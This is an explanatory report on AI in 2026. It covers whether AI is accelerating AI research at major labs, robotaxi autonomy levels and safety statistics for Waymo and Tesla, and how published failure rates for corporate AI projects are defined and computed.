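Under the same assumptions about checking, a client in 2025 would have spent 10.75 hours on the ten-hour job, more than she would have spent without the agent. With Fable 5.2 she would spend about 6.9. So within 13 months, agents went from adding to her work to saving her about three hours. This is probably the strongest evidence that progress on tests carries over to messy paid work. But the results also undercut any claim that agents can now replace freelancers unsupervised, because the best one still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects, and the client doesn't know in advance which ones.

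### Are agents speeding up AI research?

AI companies have a particular reason to care about software agents, because agents that do AI research could help build better agents, with each generation speeding up the next. In autumn 2026, studies of two leading companies had apparently opposite findings on whether this had begun.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

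The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep. Naam also points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of this time, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

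Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a weaker explanation for the change after October 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But OpenAI released the first one in 2024, well inside METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain the later change.

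Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable motive, but also a convenient one for a company about to sell shares. In METR's favour, it took no payment from Anthropic, and Zvi notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

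Staff estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees in informal polls estimated speed-ups as high as twelvefold, and that METR largely discounted these estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means agents are as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. METR's trials with programmers gave further reason to distrust such self-reports.

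Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect of coding agents from merged code instead. He calculates that the agents must have at least doubled each researcher's effective output if Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code involved no padding or loss of quality. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one. Doubling each researcher's output also may not double the pace of progress, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

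Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

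This is also the company's own account, based on an index that outsiders can't inspect. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Either something changed within weeks or he was describing much the same facts more favorably.

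The two companies could both be right, since one may use agents more effectively than the other. OpenAI seems to fall in between. Its version of the capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the periods differ and the models may too. The evidence makes a real speed-up at Anthropic likely, but it does not show that AI has doubled the pace of the whole industry.

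It is even weaker support for the claim that AI now builds itself. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. When OpenAI's researchers named core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, with the company's coding agent, Codex. One said his main idea only started working well after Codex suggested a change.

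## Full autonomy on the road

Companies promised self-driving cars long before they promised software agents that work unsupervised, so the promises about cars have a much longer record to check. Most missed their dates by years. Driverless taxis now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week, but whether that fulfills the promises depends on what people meant by "self-driving".

### Six levels and three meanings

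The usual scale for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE, an association of vehicle engineers.

| Level | SAE's name | What the person in the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervise constantly while the car steers and controls its speed |
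| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set places and conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere a person could drive |

The biggest legal and practical step is from Level 2 to Level 3. According to the SAE chart printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "you are driving" at Level 2, even with your feet off the pedals.

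Level 3 and 4 features have an operational design domain, which *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city in any weather except snow. Regulators also set their own limits. In November 2025 California extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The extension did not change the cars' automation level, which remained Level 4.

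"Full self-driving" can mean three different things. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has faced legal action over marketing it under that name. Waymo runs a Level 4 service, in which the car needs no driver but stays within cities the company has mapped. The phrase most naturally suggests Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere, which no company sells.

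### A decade of missed dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the best-known promises, but he had plenty of company.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | About 2018 | Missed |
| Musk, June 2016 | "Complete autonomy", safer than a human | Mid-2018 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to Times Square without a single touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
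| Musk, March 2018 | Self-driving covers essentially all kinds of driving | End of 2019 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff on board |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
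| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Small public service in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day | 2020 | About 70,000 a day in 2026 |

The source for the first four rows is a collection of Musk's remarks in a forum post, *Tesla Settles Another Fatality Case Out of Court*. He also said in June 2016 that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem". This was hype when he said it, because the driver-assistance system Tesla was selling needed constant supervision. He made similar forecasts in each of the next several years, usually for the end of the same year.

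Waymo's row is the most informative because Waymo succeeded and became the leading American company. Even so, six years after its target date, it was giving about 7% of the rides it had said it would have enough cars to provide.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise carried members of the public in cars without drivers. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged her and probably made her injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors abandoned its robotaxi business in December 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists this crash and one in 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, as two that were enough to shut down whole programmes.

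In 2010 the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, which came due in March 2026. Lee won. Even with a sixteen-year deadline, the winner of such a bet can depend on its wording. When this one came due, members of the public could ride in driverless taxis in several American cities, but driverless cars had plainly not replaced ordinary driving.

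### Where the cars run now

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has about 4,000 cars and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

Freeways have been much harder for Waymo than city streets. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. One of its engineering directors warned at the same event that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and these were the two things that later went wrong.

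Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other market too. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

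WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who pointed out that losing freeways makes airport trips much less attractive, and that those trips are a huge part of what the business could earn. So a narrower operating domain can cost a company a lot of money without changing its SAE level.

Tesla started later and has grown quickly. Its service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. In January 2026 Musk announced drives with "no safety monitor in the car". This was accurate but carefully worded, since SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* describes another Tesla following behind, apparently with the monitor in it. By March the unsupervised fleet had peaked at eight cars and perhaps shrunk to four, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised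 Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

By November the service ran without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and with them in the San Francisco Bay Area, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported. The Texas register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas on 17 November, up from 42 in late May, compared with 1,321 vehicles for Waymo. But Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders.

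The gap between registered and working cars may be large. On 22 September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that only eight cars had been active in Austin over the previous week. Yet Tesla says its cars had driven 2.1 million miles there with no monitor by 18 October. Eight cars could not have driven much of that, so either the count missed most of the fleet or the fleet grew enormously in the next four weeks. Outsiders can't tell how many Teslas are on the road with no person on board.

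Tesla's mileage claims need the same care. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), the company's first robotaxi safety report counted 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October, and left out the Bay Area because a safety driver is compulsory there. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving. If it didn't, Tesla's robotaxis drove more than twice as many driverless miles in the six weeks after 18 October as in the nine months before.

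In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo at the time. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller services.

### The people at the other end of the line

An empty car may still get help from a person working remotely. The SAE standard distinguishes two kinds of help, as Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* explains. In remote assistance, the car does the driving but can request guidance from a person, such as whether it may go around a blocked lane. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link, so the car has a human driver outside the car.

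Waymo uses remote assistance but says its cars have no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely" (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). Outsiders can't easily check such statements because, as Teoh and colleagues complain, federal crash reports put remote assistance and remote driving in one category. Tesla's position is less clear. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter highly critical of the company, found five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's crash reports and questions whether the cars are Level 4 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). Five is a small number, though, and freeing a stuck car at walking pace is very different from watching every mile.

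The number of remote staff shows how much human work the car has replaced. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. At 3%, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need an average of 30 remote staff, plus some more for busy periods. If each car needed its own remote monitor, the fleet would need 1,000 people at a time, and the company would have relocated its drivers rather than replaced them. Both fleets could provide the same number of rides, with the same safety record and nobody in the front seats. A company that claims full autonomy should therefore publish how often its cars get remote help and how many remote staff are on shift.

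### How Waymo gets to 82%

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, using a method from their peer-reviewed papers, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It works like this:

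1. They count Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal law requires, including any crash in which somebody alleges an injury, no matter who was at fault.
2. They take human crashes from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100.
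4. They raise the human figure, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.
5. They give more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

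Waymo's safety advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The smaller reduction makes sense because even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The best outside check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They handled under-reporting differently, by reading the account of each driverless-car crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

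Two methods with different weaknesses produced nearly the same result on injuries, which is strong evidence that the advantage is real. Their one shared weakness is that both rely on Waymo's count of driverless miles.

Reviewers have also objected that about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This lowers the injury rate even if Waymo drives no better, although it can't explain the lower overall crash rate. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but it overstates Waymo's benefit if the rides mostly replace trips with sober taxi drivers in new cars. Waymo says nobody publishes the data needed to test that.

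In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also thinks current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Because the human benchmark excludes freeways, the 82% figure doesn't address California's complaint.

### How many miles without a death?

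Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to compare them. Suppose people have *r* deaths per mile. The chance that an equally safe car drives *m* miles without a death is

*P* = e^(−*rm*)

To claim with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, a company needs them to drive enough miles without a death that the chance of doing so at the human rate, *r*, is 5% or less. The minimum distance is *m* = −ln(0.05) / *r*, or about 3/*r*. At the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this is roughly 275 million miles, a figure the RAND Corporation made well known in 2016.

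Waymo's 271 million miles come close, but they were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, a report on Waymo's record in Phoenix. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the comparison counts deaths involving human drivers regardless of blame, so it has to count this one too.

The national rate is also the wrong one for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads. The insurance institute's figures allow a better match. In Waymo's areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeway, which is 2.2 per 100 million. The higher human rate makes the test easier to pass:

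| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo passes the comparison with the local rate but fails the one with the national rate, and with two it fails both. A result that depends on a single crash is too fragile to advertise, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) says that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the spring quarter alone, so it may have enough soon. Even then, the calculation treats all those miles as driven by one unchanging driver, although Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new cities.

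Waymo has driven more than enough miles to show that it has fewer injury crashes on city streets in the five metropolitan areas it analysed. Those miles don't show how its cars would perform in heavy snow, which those areas don't get, or how safe another company's cars are.

The formula also shows how strong the evidence from Tesla's clean record is. In July Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Tesla's own later benchmark, human drivers average about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, so an ordinary driver would have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one, which makes the July figure very weak evidence. By October Tesla was reporting no injuries in 3.1 million miles, where its benchmark predicts 9.1 injury crashes. An ordinary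 driver would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching that. If the benchmark is fair and the reports are complete, the October record is real evidence about injury crashes, but it is almost no evidence about deaths.

### Late, and within limits

Companies missed their dates for full autonomy year after year, then delivered a more limited version that works in particular cities with staff on call. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so anyone who had concluded from the missed dates in 2019 that such taxis would never come was wrong within about a year. In 2016, Musk led people to expect a car that could drive itself anywhere by 2018, and no such car exists yet. The limits on existing services can also tighten again, as they did for Waymo on the freeways in November.

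## Why AI projects fail in companies and how failure is counted

Companies have no agreed test for whether an AI project has succeeded, and published failure rates range from 17% to 97%. Many of these projects do disappoint the people who paid for them, but much of the difference between the rates comes from how each publisher defined failure.

### Five outcomes with one name

Suppose an insurer runs a pilot, a limited trial before regular use, of an AI system that summarises claims. People might say the project failed in any of these cases:

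1. The pilot ends and the insurer never puts the system into regular use.
2. The insurer puts it into use, then withdraws it.
3. Staff use it every day, but the accountants can't find any effect on profit.
4. Profit rises, but by less than the project's sponsors promised.
5. The system meets a modest target, but nobody would call its value large.

A sensible manager would be pleased with the fifth outcome, but if a survey asked her whether AI had brought "significant" value, she would have to say no, and her company would be counted as a failure.

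The failure rate also depends on whether the survey counts projects or companies. If the insurer runs ten pilots, and two make a lot of money while the other eight fail, its projects have an 80% failure rate, but the company as a whole has succeeded.

### Where the 95% comes from

The most famous failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives.

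The number spread through a Fortune newsletter by Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, whose headline was that 95% of generative AI *pilots* were failing. The newsletter also described a different sample, with 150 interviews and 350 employees. The headline doesn't follow from NANDA's own data on tools built for a specific task. Out of every 100 organisations:

- 40 never evaluated such a tool
- 40 evaluated one but didn't pilot it
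- 15 piloted one without success
- 5 piloted one and succeeded

The 95% therefore includes 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, 5 succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. The podcaster Robert Wiblin makes this correction, and Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) also argues that a methodical reader would struggle to get 95% from the report. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better. Half of the organisations piloted one and 40% implemented one successfully. Challapally and colleagues put the success rate at about 83%, or a failure rate of 17%.

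The definition of success also varies. In the summary, success is first defined as reaching production, meaning regular use, and then as "extracting millions in value". Under the main chart, it is a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives have remarked on. In the appendix, it is deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day could meet the regular-use definition but not the "millions in value" one, and none of the definitions measures "zero return".

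The time window was also too short for large companies. Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot, but found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. They concede that measuring at six months may understate success.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. If the percentages are based on the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% even if the sample were random, and this one consisted of people who were willing to talk. Wiblin is right that the 95% is wrong, but he goes too far in saying that the real finding points in "roughly the opposite direction", because three failed pilots out of four would still be a poor result.

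NANDA also had a stake in the diagnosis, because it develops infrastructure that lets AI agents work together. The report concludes that company tools fail because they don't learn, and it recommends agents with memory. It names NANDA among the frameworks that will supply them and warns buyers that their window is "rapidly closing". The diagnosis may still be right, since users did complain of tools that kept making the same mistakes.

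### Where the 80%, 42% and 40% come from

People usually credit the claim that 80% of AI projects fail to RAND, an American research institute. RAND's 2024 study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, used interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers to examine why projects fail, and didn't count failures. Its widely quoted sentence about the 80% begins "By some estimates", as reproduced in *AI Apocalypse*. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes the figure to research that RAND cited.

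Other writers have described the RAND study less carefully. MyBusinessFuture gives the failure rate as 80.3% and calls the study a meta-analysis of 65 company AI initiatives, but 65 is the number of people RAND interviewed. A rate of 80.3% is also impossible with 65 projects, since 52 failures would be 80.0% and 53 would be 81.5%. Some vendors claim that RAND tracked 2,400 projects. RAND's summary and table of contents describe interviews and list no such data, so that figure almost certainly came from another source.

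S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe in 2025. According to WorkOS (2025), a software vendor, the survey found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives that year, up from 17% in 2024. The average company had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept (small tests of whether an idea can work) before they reached production.

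The 42% is a share of companies, not of projects. A company that tried ten ideas, dropped six and profited from four would be included. But WorkOS writes that 42% of companies "will walk away from their AI bets", which suggests they are giving up on AI altogether. The rise from 17% could mean that AI disappointed more companies in 2025, or that more of them had enough experiments running to start choosing among them.

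The 40% figure comes from a 2025 forecast by Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology executives. Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027. The forecast period has a year left, so the figure isn't evidence that agent projects have failed.

### What companies reported in 2026

Gartner surveyed 2,002 technology executives between May and July 2026. Only 13% reported significant or transformational value from AI so far, and about one use case in five succeeded, according to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026). But Gartner also found that 58% of executives reported a positive return on AI, according to ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (2026).

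These findings are compatible, because one good project can pay for several bad ones. If five projects cost $100,000 each and only one earns anything, bringing in $700,000, the company makes $200,000 with a failure rate of 80%. The number of successes can also grow while the success rate stays the same. In IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments* (2026), Gartner's Alicia Mullery says the average number of AI use cases rose by 400% between 2024 and 2025. If one in five succeeded in both years, companies had five times as many successes in 2025 as in 2024.

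*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. They came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's contribution to the world economy, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. While 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% attributed any of their organisation's profit (before interest and tax) to it, about the same as in 2025. Just 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant, which is how McKinsey defines high performers.

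Both halves of that comparison are respondents' opinions. People are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's trials with programmers found. Few respondents can have calculated what profit would have been without AI, so the 63% who reported no effect on profit may not have measured the effect.

Firms do even worse against their own targets. According to ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’*, Gartner found that only 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted through higher productivity. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 56% of chief executives reported no significant financial benefit from AI. Express Computer's *0% of IT Work Will Be Human-Only by 2030* (2025) cites an earlier Gartner survey of 506 technology leaders, conducted in May 2025, in which 74% were breaking even or losing money on AI. That figure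 groups breaking even with losing money, although a project that breaks even in its first year may do well in its second.

Here are the rates in order:

| What counts as failure | Rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot not successfully implemented | 17% | Organisations that piloted one | Challapally and colleagues |
| No positive return reported | 42% | Executives | ITPro, on Gartner |
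| Idea scrapped before production | 46% | Proofs of concept | WorkOS, on S&P Global |
| No significant financial benefit | 56% | Chief executives | ITPro, on PwC |
| No effect on profit reported | 63% | Survey respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Break-even or a loss | 74% | Technology leaders | Express Computer, on Gartner |
| No marked benefit from a task-specific tool | 75% | Organisations that piloted one | Challapally and colleagues |
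| No significant or transformational value | 87% | Technology executives | IT-Online, on Gartner |
| Not a "high performer" | 94% | Survey respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| No marked benefit, counting those that never tried | 95% | All organisations | Challapally and colleagues |
| Desired cost savings not achieved | 97% | Organisations | ITPro, on Gartner |

The failure rates mostly rise with the strictness of the test. People who want to call AI useless and people who sell it can therefore both quote real figures from the table, using the high rates at the bottom or the low rates at the top.

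Several of these publishers also sell help with the problems they report. McKinsey advises companies on reorganising their work around AI, and reports that high performers reorganise theirs. Gartner (2026) ends a release about poor returns by promoting its own guidance and its AskGartner AI tool. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* invites readers to "Talk to us". Gartner's "vanguards", McKinsey's high performers and NANDA's organisations on the right side of the divide are all small groups that succeed by doing roughly what the publisher recommends. The survey answers may well be honest, but reporting a high failure rate and a small successful group is also a very good way to sell these services.

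### How projects go wrong

Most evidence about why AI projects fail comes from asking people afterwards, and the answers depend on who is asked. RAND interviewed people who build AI systems, and they put leadership first among the causes. Leaders might have ordered the causes differently. Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes a better method, in which three researchers embedded themselves with software developers at a multinational fashion company between October 2019 and December 2023 and followed its AI projects as they happened. One of them, Arvind Karunakaran, locates the trouble "in these very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees.

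**The company chooses the technology first.** Executives feel pressure to use AI, so they start with the tool and look for a use. RAND advises them to focus on the problem instead. A retailer might order a model that finds the price at which a product will sell, when it needs the price that earns the most profit. The retailer could then lose money even if the model works as ordered.

The popularity of a type of AI project is a poor guide to whether it will pay off. In a survey of 1,303 people at companies with revenue of at least $50 million, Gartner found that the most common AI projects in IT departments were detecting security threats and automating the service desk, each at 54%. Neither was among the three uses with the most reports of positive returns. Managing IT equipment and its costs had the most.

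**The necessary knowledge is not written down.** An experienced buyer knows that one supplier is always late in December and that another will match a rival's price if she phones. The purchasing database contains only the orders, so an AI system that learns from it will make choices that look reasonable to everyone except the buyer. MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that Gartner advises procurement departments to write down the trade-offs, exceptions and reasons for calling in a manager before expanding the use of agents. Only 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when it needs a person's approval.

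**The demonstration uses clean samples.** Suppose a system reads 99% of typed invoices correctly but only 80% of photographed ones. A salesman who demonstrates it only on typed invoices can truthfully claim 99% accuracy. If half of the customer's invoices are photographs, the system will read only 89.5% of them all correctly, and its error rate will be more than ten times that in the demonstration. One chief information officer told Challapally and colleagues that of the dozens of demonstrations he had seen that year, "Maybe one or two are genuinely useful."

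**The work around the tool stays the same.** A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time saves her firm nothing if the contract waits a week for a partner's signature. At the software firms that adopted coding tools, slower code review used up part of the gain. Other tasks can also absorb the time saved. ITPro reports that Gartner found employees put only 21% of the time AI freed up into more innovative work.

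McKinsey's strongest evidence is about this cause. Nearly three-quarters of its high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. There were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned their workflows were high performers, against about 2% of the rest. The difference is large, but roughly five in six redesigns did not produce a high performer. Causation could also run the other way, because a company already making money from AI has good reason to rebuild its work around it.

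**Most companies lack rules for stopping AI projects.** A struggling pilot always seems one fix away from working, and each fix costs little compared with what the company has already spent. Only 31% of the 2,002 executives Gartner surveyed had guidelines for when a pilot should not go into production, and only 17% had them for abandoning low-value systems already in use, according to IT-Online. Organisations with guidelines for pilots were 2.3 times as likely to be "vanguards", a group that made up 11% of the sample. This implies that about 18% of organisations with those guidelines were vanguards, compared with 8% of those without.

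Companies can also stop too early. RAND advises leaders not to begin an AI project unless they are prepared to keep the team on that problem for at least a year. A company can follow both this advice and Gartner's, which seem to conflict, by agreeing at the start what result would justify continuing and when it will check. That gives it a reason to continue through a bad month early on and to stop if the results are still bad at the end of the year.

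### A contract tool and an outsourcing bill

Challapally and colleagues describe a mid-sized company that spent $50,000 on a specialised tool for analysing contracts. One of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT, at $20 a month, for drafting because the purchased tool gave rigid summaries, while ChatGPT let her revise until she had what she wanted. The vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. If so, the purchased tool did worse because of the software built around the model, not the model itself.

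The lawyer wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for her most important contracts, because it forgot each client's preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. A survey would probably record the contract tool as a failure and might miss her use of ChatGPT. Only 40% of the companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of them said they regularly used personal ones for work.

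The clearest successes in the same report come from work that companies used to outsource. In financial services, AI saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. Other companies ended contracts for customer service and document processing and saved between $2 million and $10 million a year. These are anonymous accounts from the companies themselves, but there are good reasons to expect outsourced work to suit AI. A company has to write down what it wants from a contractor, so much less of the knowledge is in somebody's head. The company also knows what each case costs. When the project works, the company stops paying the contractor, and that saving is much easier to count than ten minutes saved by each of a thousand employees.

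### What review and errors cost

AI can do a task for a small fraction of what people cost and still save very little. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 customer cases to handle, which cost $6 each with people and $0.50 each with AI. Switching to AI appears to cut the bill from $6,000 to $500, a saving of 92%.

If an employee reviews every output at $3 each, the reviews add $3,000, which brings the total to $3,500 and cuts the saving to 42%.

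The company could skip the review. But if 5% of the outputs are wrong and each mistake costs $100 in refunds, complaints and lost customers, 50 mistakes add $5,000. The total is then $5,500 and the saving is 8%. Let *h* be the human cost per case, *a* the AI cost and *L* the loss from an error. Unreviewed AI saves money only if its error rate *e* satisfies

*e* < (*h* − *a*) / *L*

The break-even error rate here is 5.50 / 100, or 5.5%. At an error rate of 6%, the company would lose money by using AI, even though the AI costs a twelfth as much as its staff.

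Reviewing only some of the cases works better. Suppose the company can identify the riskiest fifth, which contain four-fifths of the errors, and its reviewers catch every error in the cases they review. It then pays $600 for 200 reviews and $1,000 for the ten errors that get through.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $6,000 | – |
| AI, with no errors and no review | $500 | 92% |
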